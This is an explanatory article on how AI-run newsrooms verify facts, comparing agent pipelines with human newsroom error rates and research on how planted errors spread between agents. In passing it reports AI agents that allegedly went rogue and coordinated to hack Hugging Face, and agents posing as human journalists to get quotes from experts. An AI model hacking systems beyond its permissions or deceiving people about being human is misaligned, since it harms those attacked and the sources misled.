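# Verifying facts in AI publishing pipelines with no human checkpoint

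## How newsrooms run by AI agents work

An AI-native newsroom is a news outlet that built its editorial work around AI models from the start, rather than adding them to what existing reporters and editors do. Software watches the sources, does the research and writes the articles, and at some outlets it also chooses the stories and publishes them. The Ukrainian journalist Katya Gorchinskaya's database of AI projects, Jindex.ai, listed about 30 such outlets worldwide in October 2026. Kahn (2026) spoke to five of the people behind them, in Canada, Croatia, Italy and the United States, for *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism first published the feature, and Nieman Lab republished it on 1 December.

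The outlets differ most in how much they leave to people. At some, an editor reads every story. Others have no human checkpoint, meaning they can publish an article without a person's approval. If a model at one of those outlets invents a quotation, only software can catch it before publication.

Nobody has independently audited how accurate these newsrooms are. Kahn's feature did not attempt it, as Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news*, points out, and most of the detail about how the systems work comes from their founders. (Abu-Fadel's article, a summary of the feature, is itself an AI draft that human editors revised.)

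### One news item, from signal to publication

An invented example introduces the vocabulary. At 9:02 one morning, a town council posts the minutes of the previous night's meeting. The minutes record a vote of 7 to 4 to close the Mill Street bridge for repairs from 3 March, at a cost of €240,000.

An agent finds the minutes. An agent is an AI model with a task and some tools, such as web search or access to a publishing system, that acts over several steps without a person prompting it at each one. Aspen Digital contrasts agents with the writing assistants that publishers have tried out for years: an assistant speeds up a journalist's work, while an agent can do parts of the job alone. This particular agent has the task of watching local government websites. It rates the bridge closure as news and passes the minutes to a research agent, which searches for background and turns up a two-year-old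 article about traffic on the bridge. A writing agent then produces four sentences:

> The town council voted 7–4 on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge from 3 March. The repairs will cost €420,000. About 9,000 vehicles cross the bridge every day. "Safety has to come first," said councillor Marta Lind.

The whole chain is a pipeline, a series of agents and programs that each work on the previous one's output. Some steps don't need an AI model. An ordinary program can fetch the council's page every ten minutes or throw out duplicates.

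A claim is a single statement that can be true or false and that someone can check separately. The draft's four sentences contain more than four claims. The first sentence alone gives the result of the vote, the count, the day and the date of the closure, all of which are correct. The cost is wrong because the model swapped two digits. The traffic figure was right two years ago but may not be now. The quotation is a fabrication, which means a fact, quotation, person or source that a model has invented (many writers call it a hallucination). The minutes contain no such remark, and the council has no member named Lind.

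These faults need different kinds of checking. Comparing the cost with the passage in the minutes plainly shows the mismatch, but there is nothing to compare the quotation with. If a search finds no trace of Marta Lind, she might not exist, or the search might just have missed the page that mentions her.

A checker is a program or model that judges whether a claim, quotation or citation is correct. Its verdict affects the article only if the pipeline has a gate, a point at which a checker can stop a text, correct it or send it back. Without a gate, the verdict might go into a log file while the article goes live at 9:08 with a quotation from a councillor who does not exist. With a gate after the writing stage, the pipeline could replace €420,000 with €240,000, return the traffic figure to the research agent for a more recent source, and hold the article until the writing agent has removed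 the quotation. These steps are easier if the pipeline keeps a claim record, which links each claim to the passage it is based on.

Checkers also make mistakes. One may pass an invented quotation, and another may flag a correct vote count, perhaps because an earlier draft of the minutes gave a different one. A gate that can make corrections would then add an error to an accurate article.

### Redazione Zero

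Redazione Zero, an Italian general-news site, is about as close to this scheme as any outlet that journalists have described. Its publisher, the software developer and entrepreneur Emilio Salmeri, described the process to Kahn. Every morning, two agents using models from Anthropic and OpenAI gather news independently, and automated checks filter what they find. The system then selects the day's stories and writes them under an editorial charter published on the site. Separate AI verifiers fact-check the finished articles and block any in which they detect a problem. Finally, an AI editor writes an editorial explaining the day's choices. Salmeri sets the rules and safeguards but does not select, review or approve stories before they appear.

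The pipeline has gates in two places, one after news gathering and one after writing. Having two gatherers probably helps with coverage, since one model may pick up a story that the other misses. It helps less with accuracy, because when both agents return the same story, they may have read the same mistaken report, in which case their agreement adds no evidence. The daily editorial gives readers a stated reason they can dispute, but it comes too late to catch a wrong fact.

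Redazione Zero's charter bans crime and court reporting. It allows health coverage only within strict limits, which exclude medical advice and any information about dosages, and it forbids making a minor identifiable. Salmeri, who is responsible for whatever the site publishes, told Kahn that "the hardest rules of the charter sit exactly where my responsibility is greatest". Errors in these subjects can do more harm than a wrong opening date for an exhibition. A false report that a named man is accused of fraud can ruin him, and a misplaced decimal point in a dose can injure a reader.

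Banning a subject has a large advantage over fact-checking as a safeguard, because the software only has to recognise what a story is about, which is much easier than establishing whether it is true. If the system never writes an article about a court case, there is no risk of a verifier missing a false statement about the defendant in it. The drawbacks are that a general-news site has no court coverage and that some stories are hard to classify, such as a minister's resignation over an indictment, which is about both politics and the courts.

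People become involved again after publication. Readers can challenge an article and get a reply within 48 hours, Abu-Fadel reports, and Salmeri makes the final decision on corrections and withdrawals. "The system writes, but it does ..." he says. This keeps the models from judging complaints about their own output, but it depends on a reader noticing the mistake and writing in. Two days is also a long time on a news site, and many people who read the original article will never see the reply.

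Redazione Zero has published four corrections so far. One involved a misinterpreted fact-check, but Abu-Fadel gives no further detail. The system may have misread a verdict from its own verifiers, or it may have misread someone else's fact-checking article. Such articles usually repeat a false statement in order to rebut it, and a model that mistakes the statement for the finding will report the opposite of what the fact-checkers concluded. In either case, material meant to prevent errors helped cause one. Adding more checks does not automatically make a pipeline safer, because a later step has to read the result of each check and can get it wrong.

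Four corrections are little evidence of a good record without the number of articles published, especially when nobody outside the site has looked for mistakes. They could cover nearly all the errors or only those that somebody happened to report. Salmeri calls the project experimental and says he is still trying to understand how well it can work.

### Where other newsrooms keep a person

RuntimeWire, an American site covering startups and AI, is known for one story. The technologist Ryan Merket founded it in May 2026 and is its editor-in-chief. That August, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, OpenAI staff disclosed how more than 1,200 of the company's own AI agents had gone rogue and communicated with one another to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Merket was not at the session. According to Salkever's *What if agentic AI is better at the news than humans*,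 he saw an OpenAI executive's post about it on X, copied the livestream's transcript before the speakers had finished, and gave it to his agents. The agents compared it with information about the speakers, official materials and existing records of the incident. The first version of the story was online about six minutes after Merket supplied the transcript. *Wired* also covered the talk quickly, but its story appeared more than three hours later, according to its reporter's account in Roush (2026), *When an AI news site breaks a story*.

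Software researched and wrote the story in those six minutes, but only after Merket himself had spotted the disclosure, judged that it was news, and considered the public record strong enough to publish on. Kahn does not report whether Merket also read the finished text before it went out. The story was also fairly easy to verify. Employees of a company were describing that company's own incident in public, so the system mainly had to report their statements accurately. A rumour from an anonymous account would have been much harder to check. Merket says that his system holds a story when the evidence is thin, when it cannot verify an account, or when it cannot attribute a central fact to anyone, but the Black Hat talk presented none of these problems.

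It is less clear how much of the rest of the site's output Merket sees. RuntimeWire says its process starts and ends with people, a description that Gizmodo's *An AI-powered news site scooped human journalists* repeated. But Ingram writes in *A replay of the “are bloggers journalists?” debate but with AI* that many of the site's articles are published automatically or with minimal human oversight. Both descriptions can be accurate if "people" means a person who designs the process and deals with its failures, and Merket does list "deciding what can be published automatically" among his duties.

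Moj Kraj, in Croatia, produces roughly 100 local news drafts a day, covering more than 124 localities from over 2,000 sources. Its system, developed by Tihomir Jauk, scores the drafts on several factors, including neutrality, and only 20 to 30 a day clear the threshold for publication. Humans decide what to score and where to set the threshold. A verifier can block an article over one wrong fact, but if a score simply adds up several qualities, a balanced, well-written draft with a wrong date can still outscore a clumsy but accurate one.

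Tucson Daily Brief, in Arizona, automatically publishes routine items that it aggregates from RSS feeds (machine-readable lists of a website's new posts), but holds more consequential coverage for a person to review. The founder, Nicholas De Leon, edits and fact-checks every town hall story drafted by what he calls a "live AI reporter". He estimates that these drafts are about 90% ready for publication, but the errors aren't marked, so he has to check every name to find one that is wrong.

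Olivier Robichaud, the editor-in-chief and only human hire at *Journal Métro* in Montreal, verifies every AI draft before publication. The publishing group Mediahuis has been testing a similar arrangement for routine news. One agent may scan feeds from parliament, another writes, and others handle fact-checking and legal review. A human editor makes the final decision, according to Aspen Digital, though no reporter works on the story.

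### Setting rules, approving articles and answering for errors

Somebody is in charge at each of these five newsrooms, although the phrase "no human in the loop" suggests otherwise. A person can set the pipeline's rules, approve individual articles before publication, or answer for errors afterward. Salmeri sets the rules and answers for errors but doesn't approve articles. Robichaud approves every article, and De Leon approves only the most important ones.

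Approval is the role founders are most tempted to drop, because it takes more time with every article. Salmeri had to write the ban on court reporting only once, and it applies to every story the system considers. Complaints take time only when they arrive. But spending ten minutes on each of Moj Kraj's 100 daily drafts would take more than 16 hours a day. Reading only the 20 to 30 that pass the automatic scoring would take three to five hours, so a good automatic filter can make human approval practical as well as replace it.

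Bylines blur the roles further. Every RuntimeWire story carries Merket's name because, he told Kahn, he answers for it. If a story is wrong or unfair, he said, "it is my problem to fix". On stories that publish automatically, his name means only that someone will deal with complaints, though readers will probably assume he wrote the article or at least read it.

The Italian site We-News looks like an ordinary newspaper, but AI generated its articles, pictures and bylines, including Marco Ferretti on sport and Luca Moretti on local news. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The newspaper without journalists* describes a story about Corsico, an inland town on the edge of Milan, illustrated with an artificial seaside view modelled on the Cinque Terre on the Ligurian coast. Readers can't report the error to Moretti because he doesn't exist. Italy's Order of Journalists and the journalists' union, the FNSI, have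 called for the site to shut down.

A publisher who answers for errors has good reason to build careful gates, as Salmeri's banned subjects show. But with no editor to read the draft, only the checkers, following rules that someone wrote in advance, can catch the mistake in the bridge story at 9:07.

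## How human newsrooms verify facts and how often they still err

A human newsroom can catch mistakes like those in the bridge story in several ways. Someone can reopen the council minutes, find a second source, ring the councillor, ask anyone the article criticises for a reply, check the draft line by line, or refuse to run it. Few newsrooms do all of this for every article. *Accuracy in Journalism* (Porlezza, 2019) reviewed about eighty years of research and found that most newsrooms have no formal structure for verification. Codes of ethics nearly always demand accuracy but rarely explain how to achieve it.

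### What each procedure catches

Checking against the original document catches copying errors, such as the swapped digits that turned €240,000 into €420,000. Journalists make many such errors. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), of the Japanese publisher Nikkei, sorted 234 corrections that its newspaper printed between 2020 and 2023. Wrong numbers, dates and units accounted for 79 of them. One article gave 2 tons instead of 20,000, and another gave a company's sales instead of its operating profit.

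Agents can now do this kind of checking if they have the document, but they do much worse without it. Iwamoto and colleagues planted similar errors in Nikkei articles and asked language models to find the wrong words from memory. Even GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, reached an F1 score of only 52%. (F1 combines the share of flagged words that were wrong with the share of wrong words that the model flagged. A perfect score is 100%.) Newer models may do better, but no model's memory will include a decision that a council made last night.

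A second, independent source catches the mistakes and lies of the first. But two reports based on the same press release count as one source, and newspapers often make the same errors. Porlezza describes a 1977 study of two competing papers in Tucson, in which the people named in the stories found the same mistakes in both. In German research from 1999, about one in ten news agency reports contained errors, which newspapers passed on uncorrected. An AI agent can collect ten reports of an event in seconds, but it may struggle to work out that they all come from the same original source.

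Calling the person quoted catches distorted quotations, invented ones and people who don't exist. It would have stopped the AI-invented quotations that led the technology site Ars Technica to retract an article in 2026. It would also help catch fake experts. In July, Waugh (2026) reported in *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content* that another three widely published experts, all promoted by the PR industry, appear not to exist. Skipping the call can be expensive. A jury awarded the amusement park Kentucky Kingdom just under $4 million after the station WHAS-TV reported that state inspectors thought a ride was dangerous. According to an account in American Journalism Review, the people in the report denied saying the ride was unsafe.

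Asking the accused for a response catches accusations that have an innocent explanation. For example, a company that seems to have ignored a safety order may have a letter from the regulator withdrawing it. Often nobody outside the company has seen the letter, so no search will find it. An AI agent can send the request and wait for the deadline to pass, but if the company's spam filter blocked the message, the company has had no real chance to answer.

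When someone other than the writer checks a piece line by line, they catch what the writer assumed and never looked up. *Time* magazine set up a department for this in 1923. According to Columbia Journalism Review, *Time* condensed other outlets' work into short reports, so its researchers were checking text based on other people's reporting. Many AI pipelines similarly have to check text based on reporting done by others.

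Checking for objective mistakes is probably the procedure that suits agents best. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, that looked for errors in the formulas, calculations, tables and other objective content of published AI research papers. It flagged an average of 5.9 suspected mistakes per paper at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Human experts reviewed 316 of them and confirmed 263, or 83%. Because the experts reviewed only what the checker had flagged, we can infer little about its miss rate, the share of false claims that it lets through. A faulty calculation is also easier to catch than a wrong closure date for a bridge, since the paper usually contains the numbers needed to redo the calculation.

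An editor can also catch faults that no single sentence contains. Every fact may be right, but the headline may overstate them or the evidence may be too weak to support the accusation. An agent can apply written rules on such matters and block an article, as Redazione Zero's verifiers do. Scott Maier of the University of Oregon, who has studied newspaper errors for years, writes in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* that error rates fall markedly when reporters recheck their work sentence by sentence and newsrooms hold reporters and editors accountable for mistakes. Software can repeat the rechecking as often as anyone will pay for it, but it is less clear what would replace the editor's accountability, since a model can't lose its job over a mistake.

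### The New Yorker's checking department

*The New Yorker* takes these procedures further than almost any other publication. Its checkers go through every word, including poems, fiction and captions, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Peter Canby, the department's longtime head, described the work to WNYC Studios as "reporting in reverse". The checkers take an article apart, talk to the writer's sources, and try to reach people in the article whom the reporter may never have spoken to. The team had 16 people at the time, including Canby, who together typically spoke eight or nine languages fluently.

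The magazine ran an essay about the department for its centenary in 2025. The writer's draft contained 79 errors, according to a passage quoted in Il Post's *Cosa si intende per “qualità”* (2025). A checker found misspelled names (Columbia for Colombia), a bird's kidney that should have been its liver, and a meeting between a fact-checker and Israel's deputy prime minister that seems never to have taken place, which people would call a hallucination if a model had produced it.

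The essay also describes a checker in the 1980s who found a thousand errors in one unedited issue, though it admits that this figure wouldn't survive a fact-check. Both numbers are for text that hasn't been checked, so they give an idea of how many errors good writers leave in their drafts, but not how many the checkers miss.

Checkers do much of this work by telephone. The writer spent perhaps a dozen hours on the phone with Anna about this one piece, and the checkers also talk to the writer's sources. Few publications can afford this. Poynter (2012) already called separate fact-checkers a luxury, though *Vanity Fair*, *Esquire* and *Wired* still had them and Germany's *Der Spiegel* had the largest fact-checking department in the world.

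### When agents ask and nobody answers

Calling a source to check a fact only works if the source answers. In November 2026, *The bots can write. Nobody will talk* (Pachal, 2026) described what happened when the newsletter The Media Copilot advertised for a freelance writer. At least four AI agents applied. One, Ash, announced that it was an AI and delivered a 500-word guide within a day. Pachal thought the guide was potentially publishable after a style edit and a full fact-check. Another, Winnie, offered to interview people for case studies. According to its own status report, Winnie had sent 113 emails to 63 organisations, received one reply, from Pachal, and obtained no interviews.

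This is one agent's record, with no comparison. An unknown human freelancer who sent 113 cold emails might not have done very well either. Pachal's newsletter was apparently among the 63 organisations, so some of the emails were probably pitches for work rather than interview requests.

Still, other cases suggest that the main obstacle is getting people to talk to the software, which can already hold a conversation. Amanda Hoover of *Business Insider* built an agent that conducted live virtual interviews and disclosed that it was an AI. It flattered the interviewees and skipped follow-up questions, but people did talk to it. Pachal thinks they did so because they knew Hoover and because the experiment was about AI. According to an investigation summarised by Landymore in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, agents for a site called The Wire by Acutus posed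 as human reporters and also obtained quotations from real experts.

Disclosing that it uses AI therefore seems to put an outlet at a disadvantage. Pachal cites 13 experiments by University of Arizona researchers, with more than 5,000 participants, in which disclosing the use of AI consistently lowered trust. Adding that a human had reviewed the work didn't help. An outlet could get more replies by hiding that its agents are AI, but it would then be deceiving the people it relies on for accurate information.

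Without replies, a pipeline can only compare texts with other texts. It can detect that the bridge article contradicts the minutes, but if the minutes are wrong, it needs to hear from the clerk who typed them or a councillor who was in the room. It also misses whatever nobody has written down, such as why four councillors voted against the closure. Silence is harder to interpret too. Readers may reasonably wonder why a company ignored a known reporter, but a company that ignores an agent may have just deleted another automated email.

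The loss depends on the story. RuntimeWire's report from Black Hat needed few calls because it relied on a public transcript, while an article about a landlord's treatment of tenants would need many. People might reply more often to requests to confirm a single sentence than to requests for interviews, since they want their own words reported correctly. A publisher could also employ someone to make the calls the pipeline needs. That person would not have to approve the articles, so the outlet could still publish without a human checkpoint.

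### How often newspapers get facts wrong

Human reporters can usually find someone who will talk to them, but they still publish many errors. The main evidence comes from asking people named in news stories whether the stories are accurate. Mitchell Charnley of the University of Minnesota started this research in 1936 by mailing 1,000 clippings from three Minneapolis newspapers to people named in them.

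The largest survey of this kind, which Maier published in 2005, covered 4,800 locally produced stories from 14 American newspapers. For each story, the researchers chose one primary source, usually the first person in the article with first-hand knowledge of the event, and sent that person a copy with a questionnaire. They left out sports stories, columns and reviews. According to Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007), they mailed no questionnaires until they had finished collecting a newspaper's stories, so that its reporters would not become more careful.

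The sources returned 3,287 questionnaires, a response rate of 68%, and reported at least one factual error, such as a wrong name or date, in 48% of the stories. The rate ranged from 42% at the best newspaper to 57% at the worst, according to *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012), which describes a later repeat of the survey in those two countries.

Maier also asked about subjective errors, statements that are technically correct but misleading. The table from Maier's paper that Stray reproduces shows that, with those included, 61% of stories had an error, with an average of 1.36 per story. (Some accounts give 59%, probably because Maier's collaborator Philip Meyer classified the same data differently.) People who had spotted a mistake may have been more likely to reply. But even if everyone who didn't reply had found nothing wrong, about a third of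 the 4,800 stories would still contain a factual error.

The commonest factual errors were similar in the American and Swiss surveys:

| Kind of error | US stories | Swiss stories | Average severity in the US (1 = minor, 7 = major) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misquotation | 21.0% | 26.5% | 3.0 |
| Wrong headline | 14.7% | 26.6% | 3.1 |
| Wrong number | 12.9% | 12.4% | 2.8 |
| Misspelling | 10.0% | 12.9% | 1.9 |
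| Wrong job title | 8.5% | 11.6% | 2.6 |
| Wrong name | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.1 |

The sources who reported these errors considered most of them minor. Sources also said that 28% of the American stories lacked essential information, a subjective complaint but a more frequent one than any in the table. When asked what caused the errors, they most often said the reporter hadn't understood the subject. They blamed misinformation from a source, possibly themselves, for about 1% of the faulty stories.

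In Switzerland, 504 sources answered a survey about stories in five newspapers and found factual errors in 60% of the stories. Porlezza and colleagues say that American stories traditionally pass through at least two full-time editors, while European reporters tend to review one another's work. That might explain the gap with American papers, but Swiss sources might also be stricter. In Italy the figure was 52%, but only 154 of 1,000 questionnaires were returned, so it could be far off. In Ireland in 2009, researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found errors in 29.

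Porlezza lists no replication after 2012, so the best available base rate describes printed newspapers, mostly regional ones. It may not hold for news websites in 2026.

### Who decides what counts as an error

Every check except the Irish one relied on sources to identify errors. *Newspaper Errors* (Tillinghast, 1982) tested how often reporters agreed with their sources' complaints. Sources for 270 articles in the *San Jose Mercury* and *San Jose News* alleged 200 errors, excluding those in headlines. The reporters disputed 78% of them. They accepted 46% of the alleged factual errors but 5% of the subjective ones.

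That works out to about 44 errors that both reporters and sources acknowledged, so at most one article in six contained one. Sources had found fault with nearly half of the articles. The true share is presumably somewhere in between, because reporters have their own reasons to deny mistakes. Those over 35 accepted 40% of the complaints against them, while younger colleagues accepted 14%, and a difference in accuracy seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

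Misquotation makes the problem worse for Maier's figures. It was the most common factual error in the American survey, but Tillinghast reclassified it as subjective after finding that most such complaints were matters of judgement. A councillor who regrets a remark may sincerely remember saying something milder. Some of the 48% therefore probably consists of disagreements that a recording would settle in the reporter's favour.

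Sources also miss errors. The councillor who reads the bridge story can correct the vote but may not know how many vehicles cross each day. Porlezza describes an alternative, record comparison, in which researchers check a story's facts against official records. This removes the source's self-interest, but many facts in the news have no official record. An AI checker that works from documents likewise cannot check facts that no document records.

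### How few errors newspapers correct

In a follow-up study, Maier examined whether ten newspapers had corrected 1,220 stories in which sources had identified 2,615 factual errors. The papers published corrections for 23 of those stories, just under 2%. According to Slate, none of the ten corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories.

Errors went uncorrected partly because newspapers rarely heard about them. Only about one source in ten complained. Some considered the mistake trivial, while others thought a correction would do little good or feared that the paper would retaliate, Maier writes in Nieman Reports. Even when sources did complain, newspapers rarely ran a correction. Sources for 130 stories said they had reported errors, and only four of those stories were corrected.

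A newspaper can print more corrections without making more mistakes. *The New York Times* printed about one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004, probably because it had made errors easier to report, according to Slate. If Redazione Zero corrected the same share of its flawed stories as the ten newspapers Maier studied, its four corrections would imply about 200 flawed articles.

### A fair standard for AI newsrooms

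An AI pipeline is best compared with published human journalism, including all these errors, rather than with a perfect text. If the people named in a site's stories found factual errors in 30% of them, that would be a lower rate than at any newspaper in Maier's American survey.

Error rates are comparable only if they were measured the same way. A checker that compares articles with documents can't detect when a document is wrong or when a quotation distorts an unrecorded conversation. If it reports errors in 5% of a site's stories, that doesn't show the site is more accurate than newspapers whose sources found errors in 48% of stories.

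The kinds of error matter too. Iwamoto and colleagues examined 620 false model answers from collections used to study hallucination. They found only one instance of any of the three slips that Nikkei's journalists made regularly: a wrong Japanese character with the right sound, a number with too many or too few digits, or a wrong unit. The models more often replaced a person with someone similar, such as one former prime minister with another, or gave a wrong number of the right length. These errors are harder to notice because they look plausible. More than half of the answers came from a collection whose makers had deliberately induced the errors, so the mix in real articles may differ. An outlet with fewer errors than a newspaper could still do more harm if those errors included invented quotations or accusations.

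Many pipelines also get their news from newspapers. Even an agent that rewrites a newspaper story perfectly will repeat any mistakes in it. A published correction could reveal those mistakes, but fewer than one in fifty flawed stories in Maier's follow-up study received one.

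## How errors change as they pass between agents, and where to check for them

A mistake is easiest to catch before another agent uses it. If a research agent's notes give the cost of bridge repairs as €420,000, a checker can quickly compare that figure with the council minutes. Once other agents have used the figure in a calculation and explained the result, the checker has to trace the explanation back to the calculation and then to the original figure, which may no longer be in the text.

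### From a wrong number to an approved conclusion

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) illustrates this with Boeing's accounts. Its pipeline has four agents. A Researcher extracts figures from a company's official filings, an Analyst calculates ratios and yearly changes, a Writer turns the results into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a Reviewer approves it. Each agent after the Researcher works only from the previous agent's text and does not see the filings.

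In the example, the Researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of the true $63.1 billion. At this stage, a checker could catch the mistake just by looking at the filing. The Analyst then calculates that costs rose 8.3% from the year before. That percentage isn't in the filing, so a checker would have to find the costs for both years and redo the calculation. The Writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, which a checker can't verify with arithmetic alone. The Reviewer can only check whether the report is internally consistent. It is, because everything in it follows from the same wrong number, so the Reviewer approves the analysis as well structured and soundly reasoned.

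By then the error is also harder to repair. A rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies costs of about $65.7 billion the year before. On the example's own numbers, costs therefore fell by about 4%, and the Writer has explained a rise that never happened. Replacing 71.2 with 63.1 in the finished sentence would leave the percentage, the direction and the cause all wrong. (The example is probably an illustration rather than a case from the experiments. Its error is 12.8%, and the smallest change that Singh and Pawar made to a dollar amount was 15%.)

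### What happened to 346 planted errors

Singh and Pawar used 140 questions from FinanceBench, which pairs questions about real company filings with known answers. After the Researcher finished its notes on each question, a program altered two or three of the numbers before the Analyst read the notes. It raised or lowered dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15 to 40%, and shifted percentages by 3 to 12 points. This produced 346 errors in total.

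They then ran two checkers on each agent's output. One was a model judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had to flag suspicious claims by reasoning alone, without any documents. The other was a simple program that compared the numbers with the correct answers, the evidence from the filings and the Researcher's original notes.

| Text checked | Errors found by the model judge | Errors found by the program with the answers | Errors found by at least one |
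|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's notes | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's final version | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Both checkers' ability to catch errors fell most at the Analyst's stage, which fits the idea that calculations hide the facts they start from. The Reviewer had little effect on detection. In the final versions, both checkers missed 82 of the errors, or 23.7%.

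Singh and Pawar describe those 82 errors as surviving undetected, but some had probably disappeared, because a Writer with 500 words to fill leaves some figures out. In a later experiment with a different model, more than a third of the planted errors disappeared without any checking. The falling detection rates therefore reflect both errors that became harder to recognise and errors that were no longer there. Singh and Pawar also don't report what share of true claims the judge wrongly flagged. A model told to look for suspicious numbers may well flag many correct ones.

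A more capable judge catches more errors, up to a point. When Singh and Pawar compared five models on the Researcher's notes, detection ranged from 51.4% for Meta's Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. Newer models may do better. But even Qwen caught only 86% of the altered dollar amounts, compared with 98% of the altered percentages. A margin that jumps by ten points often looks absurd, while $71.2 billion is a plausible cost for a company of Boeing's size. Even a model that reasons well has little basis for doubting that figure if it has neither read nor memorised the filing.

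### Checking early or checking with the power to act

For their main experiment, Singh and Pawar rebuilt the pipeline with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and ran it three ways. With no checks, 60.7% of the planted errors survived into the final report. With a single check after the Reviewer, 58.4% survived. With a gate at every handoff from one agent to the next, 16.2% survived. The share of reports free of planted errors was 18.6% with no checks, 20.0% with the single check and 68.6% with the gates. All the checks used the same kind of number-matching program, so Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether it happens at all.

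The experiment doesn't quite support that, because it changed both the position of the check and its power to act. The end check could detect an error in the finished report but couldn't correct it, block the report or send it back. Such a check would have left about as many errors as no check, wherever it was in the pipeline. The gates, however, marked the wrong values and gave the next agent the values to use.

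Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested whether detecting errors helps if the system can't block them. Their system splits each message between agents into individual claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It passes on those that match, blocks those that conflict and, depending on its settings, looks up the rest. In its strictest mode, it kept a planted falsehood out of the final result in 94% of runs. When they switched off blocking but left detection running at every handoff, the falsehood stayed out in only 3.1% of runs, barely more than the 2.2% with no defence at all. They had worded many of the falsehoods to be persuasive, so ordinary errors might spread less easily.

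An end check with the power to act would have had many errors to correct, since the program with the answers still found 67.1% of the errors in the Reviewer's version in the earlier experiment. Singh and Pawar did not test such a check, so nobody knows how much of the gap between 58.4% and 16.2% is due to timing. Acting late takes more work, since the pipeline has to rewrite everything that depends on the wrong number. Holding every faulty report would have stopped most of the output, because only 28 of the 140 reports in the end-check condition were clean.

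The gates also had access to the right answers, which few newsrooms could give them. A gate in a news pipeline has the source documents at best. In the bridge story, a gate could use the minutes to check the cost but not the traffic figure or the quotation.

Singh and Pawar report how many errors each gate flagged as a share of all 346. They also report how many were still in the text at each stage, so dividing one by the other gives a fairer measure of each gate:

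| Position of the gate | Errors still in the text | Errors flagged | Flagged, as a share of those still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the Researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| After the Analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| After the Writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

They conclude that nearly nine in ten errors are beyond recovery by the gate after the Writer, because it did not flag 89.3% of them. But three-quarters of the errors were no longer in the Writer's text, and the gate flagged 43% of those that were. Checking prose is therefore harder than checking notes, but it can still catch many errors.

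The advice to spend money on the earliest gate first also needs a qualification. The gate after the Researcher flagged 261 errors, or 75.4% of the total, and the other two gates raised the share flagged to only 76.9%. But 243 errors were still in the Analyst's text, so the Analyst repeated at least 158 of the flagged numbers despite the warning. The large drop came after the next gate, when the share of errors still in the text fell from 70.2% to 24.6%, compared with a fall from 92.2% to 65.9% at the same step without gates. The gate after the Analyst found few new errors, but repeating the warning probably got more of the old ones removed.

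Singh and Pawar also propose a formula for predicting survival, which multiplies the escape rates of the gates:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

This gives 10.6%. The multiplication is valid only if the gates miss errors independently, meaning that an error that passes one gate is no more likely to pass the next. In fact, 23.1% of the errors passed all three. Of those that passed the gate after the Researcher, 94% also passed the other two, compared with the 43% expected under independence. Some of these errors had dropped out of the text, so the later gates had nothing to flag. Others probably passed because all three gates miss the same kinds of error. A program that fails to match "71200", in a table with figures in millions, with "$71.2 billion" will fail again at the next handoff. AI checkers can also make correlated errors, meaning that they err on the same claims more often than they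 would by chance. A second gate is therefore more useful if it works differently, for example by redoing the Analyst's calculations from the source figures.

An error that no gate catches can still disappear when an agent leaves out the number or sentence containing it. Of the 346 errors, 80 (23.1%) passed every gate but only 56 (16.2%) survived in the final reports, so at least 24 must have dropped out this way. With no gates, 136 did. Singh and Pawar compare the formula's 10.6% with the 16.2% that survived, which makes the formula look more accurate than it is. The formula describes what gets past the gates, so the right comparison is with the 23.1%.

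Only one of the gates' 266 interventions concerned a correct value. In 87 cases, the next agent removed the wrong number without inserting the right one, leaving a gap in the report. A model rated the gated reports 3.93 out of 5 for internal consistency, compared with 4.44 for reports with the end check. The model had no access to the filings, so its ratings could not reflect the gated reports' greater accuracy.

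This supports adding an early gate, but not leaving out a late one. Facts are easiest to check when an agent has just copied them from a source. But Singh and Pawar planted every error at that point, and in a real pipeline later agents add errors too. In the bridge story, the writing agent invented Marta Lind, so no gate at the research stage could have caught that error.

### Errors that fade

Passing text from agent to agent can also remove errors. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 chains of two or three models, in which each model revised the earlier answers to questions on ten subjects, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each answer was scored from 0 to 1 for unsupported claims, where lower is better. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last.

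Jamshidi and colleagues also tracked what happened to individual claims at each handoff. The next agent corrected 35.2% of them and weakened another 19.4%, bringing them closer to what the reference facts supported. It left 21.3% as wrong as before, made 7.3% worse, and deleted 11.4%. Another 3.8% were true claims that the agent distorted or needlessly removed, which they call overcorrection. The remaining few changed in other ways.

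Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 while the score improved, which suggests that the agents removed some correct material along with the unsupported claims. In the bridge story, an agent might weaken "€420,000" to "hundreds of thousands of euros". The vaguer figure is true and would improve the score, but the reader no longer learns the exact cost. A single model with access to retrieved documents reached an accuracy of 0.815, higher than the three-agent chain.

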